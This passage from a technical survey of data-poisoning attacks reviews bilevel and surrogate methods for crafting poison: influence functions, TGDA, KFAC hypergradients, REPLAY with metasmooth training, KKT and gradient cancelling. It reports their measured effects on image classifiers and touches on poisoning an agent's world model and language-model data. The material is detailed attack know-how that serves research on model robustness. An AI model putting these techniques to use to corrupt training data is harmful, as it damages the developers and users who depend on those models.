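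Their test used synthetic data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. They trained a matrix factorisation model, which represents each user and item by a short list of numbers, for 100 steps. When they differentiated through all 100 steps, the chosen item reached the top ten for 57% of real users. Differentiating through only the last five steps reduced this to 37% but used a small fraction of the memory.

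A second model, an autoencoder, takes the clicks as inputs, so an attacker can use the direct effect alone. This attack was weak. Differentiating through many training steps as well improved it substantially, but differentiating through all 100 was not best. Tang and colleagues suspect that an inexact gradient acts like noise and helps the search escape poor local solutions. The curse of unrolling could also explain the result, since leaving out early steps may have made the gradient *more* accurate for the trained model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

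### How accurate are influence functions?

Influence functions are easier to check than a full attack. Researchers can remove a training example, retrain the network, and compare the actual change in test loss with the influence function's estimate. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) did this for networks of increasing size. They mostly retrained by continuing from the trained weights for a small fraction of the original steps, because starting over took too much compute.

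The smallest network, which classified iris flowers, had one hidden layer of five units, few enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the estimated and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51, even with damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. These experiments used no approximate linear solver, so one cannot have caused the errors.

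On handwritten digits, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Both figures are for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence. The correlation fell less steeply with depth on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where it was 0.46 for ResNet-50. For the small digit network, rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

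On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, the correlations were below 0.15, but we can conclude little about influence functions from this figure. When Basu and colleagues trained the same network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

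- Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the current weights.
- Retraining a half-trained network also continues its training, which changes the model regardless of which example is missing.
- The estimate extrapolates linearly.
- The linear solver is inexact.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network they tested. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

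They then defined a quantity that influence functions do estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a network with current weights $w^s$, it is the solution of

$$\min_w \; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f_w(x_i), f_{w^s}(x_i)\big) - \epsilon\,\ell(z,w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w^s\|^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on its training data. With squared error, the penalty $D_i$ is the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The second term reduces the weight of the example $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. When $\epsilon = 0$, even a half-trained network is at the optimum of this problem, so the formula has a valid starting point.

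The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three versions of the actual change in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digit images.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
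| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time. With a sample that small, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship, so the individual entries in the first two columns mean little, but the contrast between those columns and the last one is clear.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and suggest that the PBRF can still be used to find mislabelled examples or construct poison. The first use is convincing, because a mislabelled example can stand out without any retraining. The second seems doubtful when the victim trains from scratch, because the attacker needs to know the effect on the retrained model, and the first three gaps are errors in estimating that effect. The PBRF may be a better guide when the victim briefly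 fine-tunes a network the attacker already has. Even then, a large batch of poison is a problem, since Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

Recent work has largely accepted their diagnosis. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a remedy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) scores its estimates against the PBRF instead of against retraining. The PBRF is a sensible target for explaining an existing model, but a poisoner can learn little from a high score against it about a network that the victim has yet to train.

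### Preparing for a different training run

If the victim's training run will differ from the attacker's, the attacker can try to find poison that works for many runs. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, use the implicit formula with an approximate linear solver. After every few updates of the poison, they replace the inner network with a new one that has random weights, so that the poison can't adapt too closely to one minimum.

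Mehra and colleagues attacked networks trained with methods designed for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a certain radius of that input. The attacker made barely visible changes to training images of one CIFAR-10 class, ships, to shrink that radius. Mehra and colleagues then trained five networks from scratch on the poisoned data. For the simplest of the three training methods, the average guaranteed radius for ships fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ships classified correctly with a guarantee from 86% to 27%.

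The poison survived retraining. Mehra and colleagues attribute this to re-initialisation, but these figures are for the complete attack and don't show how much re-initialisation contributed. Results still varied between runs, with a spread of about 6 percentage points in the second measure, compared with 3 on clean data.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, start from the set of all models with a low loss on the poisoned data. Ideally, the attacker would maximise the damage done by the model in this set that the poison affects least. Finding that model is intractable, so they search only close to one trained model:

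$$\max_{D_p}\; \min_{\|v\| \le \rho} A\big(\hat w(D_p) + v\big).$$

The inner minimum takes little compute to approximate. The attack takes one step of length $\rho$ from the trained weights in the direction that most reduces the attacker's objective, then improves the poison as if the model had the resulting weights.

He and colleagues added this to several existing attacks. For targeted attacks they chose gradient matching, which replaces the nested problem with a simpler objective (described in a later section). The attacker altered 1% of the training images, and the victim trained a network of the same design from scratch. The table shows how often the victim gave the chosen image the attacker's label. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

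| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | CIFAR-10, original attack | CIFAR-10, with nearby worst case | CIFAR-100, original attack | CIFAR-100, with nearby worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73% | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| 8 | 35% | 48% | 62% | 87% |
| 4 | 10% | 17% | 11% | 32% |

Given the reported standard errors, the gains in the top row could be due to chance, but those in the middle row are too large for that. The original attack also did worse here than in the paper that introduced it, which He and colleagues attribute to training the victims for 160 epochs instead of 40. A poison's effectiveness can evidently depend on the length of training as well as on the starting weights.

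The method helped indiscriminate attacks most when the attacker could alter every training image, cutting test accuracy from 21% to 11%. With half the images altered, it cut accuracy only from 93% to 90%. Accuracy with clean data was 95%.

Nearby parameters only partly represent the models a victim might train. When the victim used a different network design, the targeted attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped from 80% to 48% for VGG11 and 42% for a vision transformer, though both rates were about 5 points higher than without the sharpness-aware modification. The main alternative is to optimise the poison against several designs and initialisations at once. With enough of them, this succeeded about as often as the sharpness-aware attack, but computing time rose steeply with each added model.

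## Can better solvers or smoother training make gradients work?

If an attack barely hurts a neural network, the network may still be fragile and the attack may be weak. Most of the attacks described so far use shortcuts to compute the gradient. If those shortcuts explain the poor results, an attack that uses a more accurate gradient should do much more damage with the same budget.

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reported an attack that fits this prediction. By changing 2.5% of the training images, they lowered a network's accuracy by 14 percentage points, while the best earlier attack they tested lowered it by less than one point. They computed the exact gradient through the whole training run, but they also had to change how the network trains. Earlier work had proposed several partial fixes.

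### Short unrolling over many networks

MetaPoison, which W. Ronny Huang and colleagues published in 2020 for targeted attacks, accepts truncation bias and tries to avoid depending on a single training run. The attacker keeps $M$ networks at different stages of training. From each one, the attacker takes $K$ training steps on the poisoned data, differentiates through those steps, and averages the results:

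$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{d}{dx}A\big(w_K^{(m)}(x)\big).$$

Lu and colleagues tested MetaPoison in 2022 with two steps and 24 networks. Two steps take little time or memory, but they capture almost none of the response along directions with low curvature. Averaging over more networks doesn't correct this, because the bias is similar in all of them.

### Total gradient descent ascent

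Lu and colleagues' own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), uses the implicit formula while the model is still training:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,B^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_w A(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_t, w_t).$$

$B$ and $H$ are the matrices defined earlier, evaluated at the current weights, and conjugate gradients solve the linear system. The learner starts from weights trained on clean data and takes 20 steps for each step the attacker takes, so the attacker never waits for training to finish. But this means the attacker applies the formula away from the optimum, where its result can have the wrong sign, as it did after one training step in the running example at $x = -1$.

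Earlier attacks adjusted poison points one at a time. Lu and colleagues trained a second network to turn ordinary training images into poisoned ones, so $x$ in the update stands for that network's parameters. The second network produces thousands of points at once, and the running time doesn't grow with the budget.

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean training set. The earlier attack is back-gradient optimisation on MNIST and MetaPoison on CIFAR-10.

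| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Earlier attack | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.53 (27 hours) | 2.79 (1.1 hours) |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.37 (239 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 1.13 (35 hours) | 4.29 (42 hours) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 2.05 (108 hours) | 5.54 (162 hours) |

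On the MNIST convolutional network, the back-gradient attack ran for about three months and achieved almost nothing. The comparison with MetaPoison is less fair because MetaPoison was built for a different goal.

The attack had to track the learner's response to work well. When Lu and colleagues kept the model at its clean weights throughout the attack, logistic regression lost only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. They also found that poison computed against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poison computed against logistic regression itself. TGDA therefore hadn't found the worst attack on logistic regression, even though that model is convex.

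### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Penalty methods never solve the linear system. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, replace "the model has finished training" with "the training loss has zero slope", and charge the attacker for breaking that rule:

$$\min_{x,\,w}\; -A(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x,w)\|^2.$$

The algorithm takes several steps in $w$, then one in $x$, and gradually raises $\gamma$. Each step in $w$ needs one Hessian-vector product, the same as a conjugate-gradient step.

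In the running example at $x = 1$, the trained weight is 0 and the true hypergradient is $2/3$. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalised objective is lowest at $w = -0.059$, slightly past the trained weight in the direction the attacker wants. The training loss rises in that direction, and its slope at this point is enough to give the attacker a gradient. As $x$ increases, the penalised objective improves at a rate of 0.62 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.663 with $\gamma = 10$, and the rate approaches $2/3$ as $\gamma$ grows.

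Mehra and Hamm assume that the trained model is unique and its Hessian invertible, but neither is true of most networks. The slope of the training loss is also zero at local maxima, so they add the training loss with a small weight that shrinks over time, to steer the search toward minima.

When several models fit the data, the method selects the one that is best for the outer objective. Mehra and Hamm count this as an advantage, which is reasonable for a developer who controls both levels of the problem, but a poisoner can't choose which model the victim's training produces. In the two-minimum example with no poison, the penalised objective is lowest near $w = 1$, which is what the attacker wants, but a victim who starts training at $w = -0.5$ ends at $w = -1$.

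The best evidence for the penalty method comes from a task other than poisoning. The task, which has the same nested structure, was to learn how much weight to give each CIFAR-10 training image when half the labels were random. The penalty method reached 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for an approximate linear solver. The main poisoning test added one image to a dog-and-fish dataset and retrained only the network's last layer. The penalty method needed smaller changes to the image than an older attack that didn't solve the nested problem. In a second poisoning test, it beat reverse-mode unrolling and roughly matched the approximate linear solver. Neither poisoning test provides much evidence about poisoning a network in which every layer trains.

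Value-function methods compare training losses instead of slopes. Let $w_T$ be the weights after a few more training steps from $w$. The gap

$$q(x,w) = \mathcal{L}(x,w) - \mathcal{L}(x,w_T)$$

is close to zero if $w$ is already well trained. BOME, a method that Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2022, holds $w_T$ fixed and moves $x$ and $w$ together. At each step it follows the outer objective and adds just enough of the gap's gradient to keep the gap shrinking. It uses only ordinary gradients, so a step takes little time, but the gap can also be small at a poor local minimum.

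### A better approximation to the curvature

Conjugate gradients converge slowly when the curvature is much greater in some directions than in others, and attackers usually stop after a few steps. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, use a matrix that is easy to invert exactly. KFAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer separately and writes its curvature as a product of two small matrices:

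$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx Q \otimes P, \qquad (Q \otimes P)^{-1} = Q^{-1} \otimes P^{-1}.$$

$P$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $Q$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, whereas $P$ and $Q$ have a million each. KFAC also leaves out the terms that can make curvature negative, which prevents the sign error that the undamped formula produces on top of a hump but also means that KFAC can't represent the hump's negative curvature.

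Liao and colleagues replaced TGDA's original solver with KFAC and again allowed 3% poison. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | TGDA, original solver | TGDA with KFAC | BOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 2.78 (0.7 hours) | 5.40 (0.4 hours) | 2.22 (0.4 hours) |
| Small network, MNIST | 98.02% | 1.48 (7.3 hours) | 3.99 (3.2 hours) | 1.63 (3.0 hours) |
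| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 2.04 (21.5 hours) | 3.44 (6.2 hours) | 2.15 (5.9 hours) |

The logistic regression result in the first row is the most informative. The model is convex, so fully solving the linear system at the trained weights would give the correct gradient, which KFAC can only approximate. The original attack must therefore have had a large error elsewhere, perhaps from stopping the solver early or estimating curvature from noisy batches. When Liao and colleagues tested both methods on cleaning mislabelled data, a different task, KFAC coped better than conjugate gradients with small batches. A defender who relied on TGDA would have underestimated the possible damage to a convex model by about half.

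The last row is harder to interpret. On a similar network with higher clean accuracy, Lu and colleagues had reported a loss of 4.29 points for the original TGDA, which is more than KFAC achieved here. Part of KFAC's advantage on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from a weak baseline.

In another of their experiments, the attacker slightly perturbs every training image to keep a model from learning from them. KFAC lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92% to 42%, while conjugate gradients lowered it to 78% and BOME to 48%. But an accurate hypergradient isn't always worth computing, since a simpler method that doesn't solve the nested problem lowered accuracy to 33% in under half an hour, while KFAC took nearly four hours.

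### Poisoning an agent's world model

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies a BOME-style search to a problem with an extra level. The victim is an agent that plans by trying out actions in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action. The poison alters the world model, which changes the agent's plans, and the attacker wants the changed plans to fail in the real environment.

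Hu and colleagues considered it intractable to optimise the data through all of these levels, so they split the problem in two. They first use the BOME-style search to look for a harmful world model that still predicts almost correctly. They then use gradient matching, a simpler objective covered in the next section, to look for data that push the victim's fine-tuning toward that model.

The attacker could alter up to 10% of 5,000 fine-tuning records. The main results use settings that favour stealth over damage. In a simulation of a running dog, the poisoned data lowered the agent's score from 637 to 478, while installing the harmful model directly lowered it to 270. The search had therefore found a very harmful model, but the poisoned data achieved less than half of its effect. On some tasks, random targets worked as well as optimised ones or better. When a robot arm had to push an object,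 random targets cut the score from 1,784 to 1,476 and optimised ones only to 1,641, though the results varied a lot between runs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the search for a target does not account for how easily data can steer training toward it.

### Recomputing the training run

Engstrom and colleagues returned to unrolling, but without truncation. Their algorithm, REPLAY, reduces the memory that reverse-mode differentiation needs by rerunning parts of training. This works only if the attacker's training run is deterministic, so they fix the order of the data and all other randomness within a run.

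Suppose training takes 10,000 steps. The attacker trains once, saving the state every 1,000 steps, then reruns the last 1,000 steps from the saved state, saving every 100 steps. The attacker then reruns the last 100 steps, saving every tenth state, and finally the last ten, saving every state. After differentiating backwards through those ten steps, the attacker deletes their states and recovers the previous ten in the same way.

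With $T$ training steps and blocks that split into $k$ parts, REPLAY stores about $k\log_k T$ states at a time and adds computation equal to about $\log_k T$ training runs. In the example, $k = 10$ and $\log_{10} 10{,}000 = 4$, so the attacker stores about 40 states instead of 10,000 and does about four extra runs. With $k = 100$, the attacker would store about 200 states and do about two extra runs. The result is the exact gradient for that run, apart from rounding.

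### Metasmooth training

For standard training routines, Engstrom and colleagues found that the exact gradient was often infinite and generally didn't help the search, which fits the exploding derivatives in the previous section. Better memory management can't fix this because the attacker's objective is itself jagged, so they changed the training.

Gradient steps work well on a function whose slope changes slowly. To measure this for a whole training routine, let $f(z)$ be the attacker's objective after training on data $z$, and choose a direction $v$ and a small distance $h$. The metasmoothness of $f$ is

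$$S = \left|\frac{f(z+2hv) - 2f(z+hv) + f(z)}{h^2}\right|,$$

which approximates the second derivative along $v$. Despite the name, a smaller $S$ means a smoother function. Computing it takes three training runs and no hypergradient.

In the two-minimum example, $S$ is much larger when one of the runs falls into the other minimum. Let $f$ be the trained weight, with training starting from $-0.5$. For poison values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the weight ends at $-1$, $-0.95$ and $-0.88$, and $S$ is about 1.2. For 0, 0.3 and 0.6, it ends at $-1$, $-0.79$ and $1.22$, because the last run falls into the other minimum, and $S$ is about 20.

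The scale of $S$ is hard to interpret, and its value depends on the attacker's goal. In practice, Engstrom and colleagues use a score based on the model's weights. They train once on the original data, once on data moved by $h$, and once on data moved by $2h$, then check whether each weight moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. A weight counts $+1$ if it does and $-1$ if it reverses. The score is the average of these values, weighted by how far each weight moved between the first and last runs. If one weight goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 0.2 to 0.1, the score is $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.6 \approx 0.67$. The maximum is 1, and here a higher score means smoother.

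This score is crude. The jump from $-0.79$ to $1.22$ would get a perfect 1, since the weight rises both times. A weight that moves away and returns exactly to its starting value adds nothing to the score, even though its path isn't smooth. Still, chaotic training should produce many reversals in a network with many weights, and the score did predict how far gradient ascent could raise the validation loss.

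Engstrom and colleagues tried various changes to ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. These changes made training smoother:

- widening the network
- placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, before the nonlinear function instead of after it
- scaling down the network's final output

For the attack, they also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling. This removed the kinks that max pooling has wherever a different value becomes the largest. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

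### The CIFAR-10 attack

The poisoning test used 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images (2.5%) with any images that had valid pixel values. The replacements started as copies of the originals. For each update, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new network from random weights on freshly shuffled data, used REPLAY to compute the gradient of its validation loss, and moved each poison coordinate a fixed distance in the direction that raised the loss. They retrained each time so that the poison wasn't tuned to one set of starting weights.

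| Training setup | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed network, gradient cancelling | 92% | 91% |
| Smoothed network, exact hypergradient | 92% | 78% |
| Standard network, poison from the smoothed one | 92.8% | 82.6% |

For comparison, a single-layer network trained on clean data reaches 83%. Gradient cancelling, the earlier attack in the table, picks a bad set of parameters, then looks for data that make training stop there. Its inventors reported a larger drop, but they didn't restrict the poison to valid images.

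The last row is good evidence that the changes to the training did not simply make the network easier to poison. The attacker computed that poison without using the standard network's gradients, yet the standard network still lost 10.2 points, more than two-thirds of what the smoothed network lost. The standard network was already fragile, and an attacker could find the weakness by optimising against a smoother version of it. The result also suggests that anyone measuring worst-case damage could smooth the surrogate model and leave the victim unchanged.

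The result weakens the tentative 2017 suggestion by Muñoz-González and colleagues that deep networks resist indiscriminate poisoning. At least some of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 came from poor attacks.

How much the new attack improves on older ones is less certain than whether it does. The only baseline, gradient cancelling, optimizes a simpler objective, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an exact gradient from the benefit of the true objective. The test also left out TGDA, which lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.5 points in Lu and colleagues' experiments. TGDA added images instead of replacing them, and the two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable, but the new attack's advantage over the best older one may be smaller than it appears in the table.

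The attacker also appears to have controlled the labels. Engstrom and colleagues show optimised labels alongside the images, and their method allows any probability distribution over the classes. A label such as 60% cat and 40% truck would not fit in a dataset that records one class per image.

### Knowledge, transfer and scale

The attacker in this test knew the other 39,000 training images and nearly everything about the training procedure except its random choices. The standard network partly tested what happens when the attacker knows less, but it was so similar to the smoothed one that it shows little about transfer to a different design. Existing results on transfer are mixed. In Lu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, poison computed against the convolutional network worked almost as well on the three-layer network as poison computed against the three-layer network itself. Poison computed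 against logistic regression lowered each network's accuracy by less than 0.3 points. He and colleagues' targeted attacks were much weaker when the victim used another architecture.

Engstrom and colleagues report no test in which the developer filters the data first. The poison images only had to have valid pixel values and didn't have to look natural, so a filter might catch many of them.

Each update of the poison also takes a lot of computation. It requires the extra training runs, and differentiating backwards through a step that itself contains a gradient takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. It also lacks the specialised software that makes normal training fast. The updates must run one after another, because each starts from the previous poison. This is manageable for CIFAR-10, where training takes about 1,900 steps if the network sees the data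 12 times, as the paper's main text states, or 2,900 if it sees the data 18 times, as its list of settings states.

The same paper uses REPLAY to choose fine-tuning data that improve a language model with two billion parameters, far more than any network in the poisoning experiments above. The calculation was easier than the model's size suggests because fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, and the quantities being optimised entered training at a single step, 150 steps before the end. The gradient therefore had to pass back through only the last 150 steps. Poison that appears throughout training would require going back through the whole run.

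## Can the nested problem be replaced by a simpler objective?

Computing an exact hypergradient for each update of the poison takes as much computation as several training runs. Many attackers therefore optimise a simpler surrogate objective that they can evaluate without retraining the model. This works only if poison that scores well on the surrogate also does damage after real training. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which is about choosing poison for language models, relates this danger to Goodhart's law, in that an optimiser working on a learned surrogate drifts toward cases where the surrogate overestimates the true objective.

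### Choosing the parameters first

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, split the problem in two. The attacker first picks harmful "decoy" parameters $w^*$, then looks for data that make training return them. The search for data needs no training, because the attacker already knows where the model should end up. The training loss must have zero slope at $w^*$, so the poison has to cancel the slope of the clean loss there:

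$$\min_{D_p}\; \Big\| \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, w^*) + \sum_{z \in D_p} \nabla_w \ell(z, w^*) \Big\|^2.$$

This is the KKT attack. If the sum reaches zero and the training loss is strictly convex, $w^*$ is the only minimum, so training must return it.

In the running example, let the target be $w^* = -0.183$. At this weight, the clean point and the penalty have a combined slope of $4w^* - 2 = -2.73$, and the poison point adds $2x(xw^*+1) = 2x - 0.366x^2$. The sum is zero only at $x = 2.73$, which is in the allowed range, so that is the one poison point that makes the trained weight equal the target. The squared sum is $0.134\,(x-2.73)^4$, which has a single minimum, so gradient descent with small steps finds the strongest attack from any start. By contrast, descent on the true distance between the trained weight and the target started at $x = -1$, moved left and got stuck at $-3$.

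The surrogate does better here than the exact gradient, but only because the target was right. That target, the weight $-0.183$, is the most harmful weight that a single poison point can produce, and finding it required solving the original problem. The KKT attack moves much of the difficulty into choosing the target.

Koh and colleagues chose the target parameters, which they called decoys, with a heuristic. They took test points on which the clean model had high loss, flipped their labels, added copies to the training data and trained a model on it. That model's parameters should do badly on the test set but still fit the clean data fairly well. A decoy that fits the clean data badly is hard to reach with little poison, because some other model will probably have a lower training loss. On the spam data described below, they made 48 decoys this way and tried them all.

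They also proved that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, an attacker who can produce certain parameters with $n$ poison points can also produce them with at most $n$ copies in total of just two distinct points, one from each class. The theorem allows fractional copies and assumes that the permitted points in each class form a convex set. For an SVM with a fixed ratio between the two classes, finding the two points is a convex problem, so standard solvers can find a global optimum.

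The main test of the KKT attack used a linear SVM spam filter, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender could use any of five anomaly filters, and each attack was scored against the filter that worked best against it. The KKT attack raised the error from 3% to 22.5%, compared with 18.3% for gradient ascent with influence functions. It reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while gradient ascent took 286 minutes. On a film review dataset too large for gradient ascent, the KKT attack raised the error from 12% to 27.8%. The attacker knew the test set in these experiments, so these are worst-case results.

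The speed depends on the model being an SVM. With logistic loss, the search for the two points is no longer convex, and with many classes there are too many class ratios to try.

### Targets out of reach

If the target is instead $w^* = -0.5$, the clean slope there is $-4$. A poison point adds $2x - x^2$, which is never more than 1, so no single point can cancel the clean slope, whether $x$ is inside the allowed range or outside it. Four points at $x = 1$ together add 4, and training with them returns $-0.5$. A single point would also be enough if the attacker could choose its label, since $(1, -2.5)$ adds a slope of 4.

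Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much poison a target needs more generally. For linear regression with unrestricted inputs and responses, any budget above zero is enough. Logistic regression is different. Let $t$ be the target model's score for a poison point, positive if the model classifies it correctly. The point's gradient in the direction of $w^*$ is then

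$$-\frac{t}{1+e^t},$$

which is never below about $-0.278$. A point can pull the model toward larger weights only if the target model classifies it correctly, and the pull fades once the model is confident. If $g_c$ is the average clean gradient at the target, the ratio of poison to clean data must therefore be at least

$$\tau = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle w^*, g_c\rangle}{0.278}\right).$$

When $\langle w^*, g_c\rangle = 0.1$, for example, no attack can make training return this target unless it adds poison equal to at least 36% of the clean data. But this threshold applies to only one target. Another equally harmful model might need less poison, so the threshold does not bound the damage an attacker can do.

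Lu and colleagues used this analysis to build an attack called gradient cancelling. It uses the KKT attack's objective with any differentiable loss and moves the poison points by gradient descent. For most targets, they used an existing method that overwrites a trained model's parameters with the most harmful change it can find within a size limit. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 3% poison. TGDA is their earlier hypergradient attack, and gradient matching is a surrogate described below.

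| Model and data | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient cancelling | Target model | Poison needed for target ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 70.9 | 115% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 24.8 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 21.7 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 24.8 | 108% |

Gradient cancelling came within about two points of the target model's damage in every row when it used as much poison as the last column lists. These thresholds are estimates. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the two-class formula because it predicted their results better than the condition they proved for many classes, which gives values 4 to 11 times lower.

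At 3%, the attack was aiming for models it could not reach, yet it still did far more damage than TGDA. The running example shows how this can happen, and how such an attack can still miss a more damaging point. If an attacker with one point aims for $w = -0.5$, the leftover slope is smallest at $x = 1$, where training returns $w = 0$ and the clean loss is 1.00. That is more damaging than hitting a modest target such as $w = 0.2$, which gives a loss of 0.64, but less damaging than choosing $x = 2.73$, which gives 1.40. At $x = 2.73$ the leftover slope at the target is twice as large, 6 instead of 3, but the curvature is three times as large, so the trained weight ends up closer to the target. The surrogate misses this point because it ignores curvature. Koh and colleagues also found that aiming for an unattainable decoy sometimes beat reaching a modest one exactly.

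The poison in the table could go outside the range of the clean data, unlike the poison in Engstrom and colleagues' test of gradient cancelling. When Lu and colleagues clipped the table's poison to that range, the accuracy loss shrank to 11.3 points for logistic regression and 5.9 for the MNIST network. The 11.3-point loss is still about twice what the best hypergradient attack in the previous section caused on logistic regression with the same budget, so even that attack understated the possible damage.

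For a neural network, zero slope at the target doesn't ensure that training reaches the target. In the two-minimum example, the slope at $w = 1$ is already zero without any poison, so gradient cancelling would meet its objective even if the victim's training ended at $-1$.

### One point at a time

Suya and colleagues keep the target model but don't require the added points to cancel the gradient of the loss there. Their algorithm trains a model on the data so far, finds the point on which this model's loss most exceeds the target model's loss, adds that point, and repeats. The attacker must retrain the model for each added point but never has to differentiate through the training.

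In the running example with the target $-0.183$, the clean model has $w = 0.5$. The loss difference is

$$(0.5x+1)^2 - (1-0.183x)^2,$$

which is largest at $x = 3$. Training with a point there gives $w = -0.182$, almost exactly the target, after a single step.

The convergence proof treats the poison points as a sequence of losses in an online learning game. The learner always switches to the model with the lowest total loss so far. If its loss on each new point kept exceeding the target's by a wide margin, the target would soon have the lower total, and the learner would have moved to it. After $T$ points, the largest loss difference between the trained model and the target is at most

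$$\frac{\alpha(T) + L_c(w^*) - L_c(\hat w_c)}{\gamma\,T},$$

where $L_c$ is the clean loss, $\hat w_c$ is the clean model, and $\gamma$ is a constant for the task. The regret $\alpha(T)$ grows only like $\log T$ for convex losses with suitable regularisation, so the bound goes to zero. It is also smaller for targets that fit the clean data well, which supports the heuristic that Koh and colleagues used.

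The same paper gives a lower bound on the number of poisoning points the attacker needs. If the attacker adds too few, some other model will have a lower training loss than the target. For $w^* = -0.5$ in the running example, the lower bound is again four points.

Suya and colleagues tried to make an SVM trained on about 15,700 census records misclassify everyone in a chosen low-income group. For one group, the attack used 1,866 points, close to the lower bound of 1,667, so it was nearly optimal for that target. For an SVM that separates the digits 1 and 7, with a target error of 5%, the attack used 1,737 points, about twice the lower bound of 874. Both attacks used a large number of points, equal to about 12% to 13% of the clean data.

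How the new attack compared with the KKT attack depended on the learner. When the goal was to lower an SVM's overall accuracy, the two did about equally well. With logistic regression on one of the census groups, accuracy on the group was 0.5% after the new attack and 95.8% after the KKT attack. Suya and colleagues attribute the KKT attack's failure to its non-convex objective for this loss. The new attack's search for the next poisoning point isn't concave with logistic loss either, but it was much easier to solve.

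### Colliding features

The surrogates so far need a complete target model. For a targeted attack on one image, that is more than the attacker cares about. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) instead starts from an ordinary "base" image $b$ of the class that the attacker wants the model to output. The attack changes $b$ slightly into a poison image $p$ whose features resemble those of the target image $t$:

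$$\min_p\; \|\phi(p) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|p-b\|^2.$$

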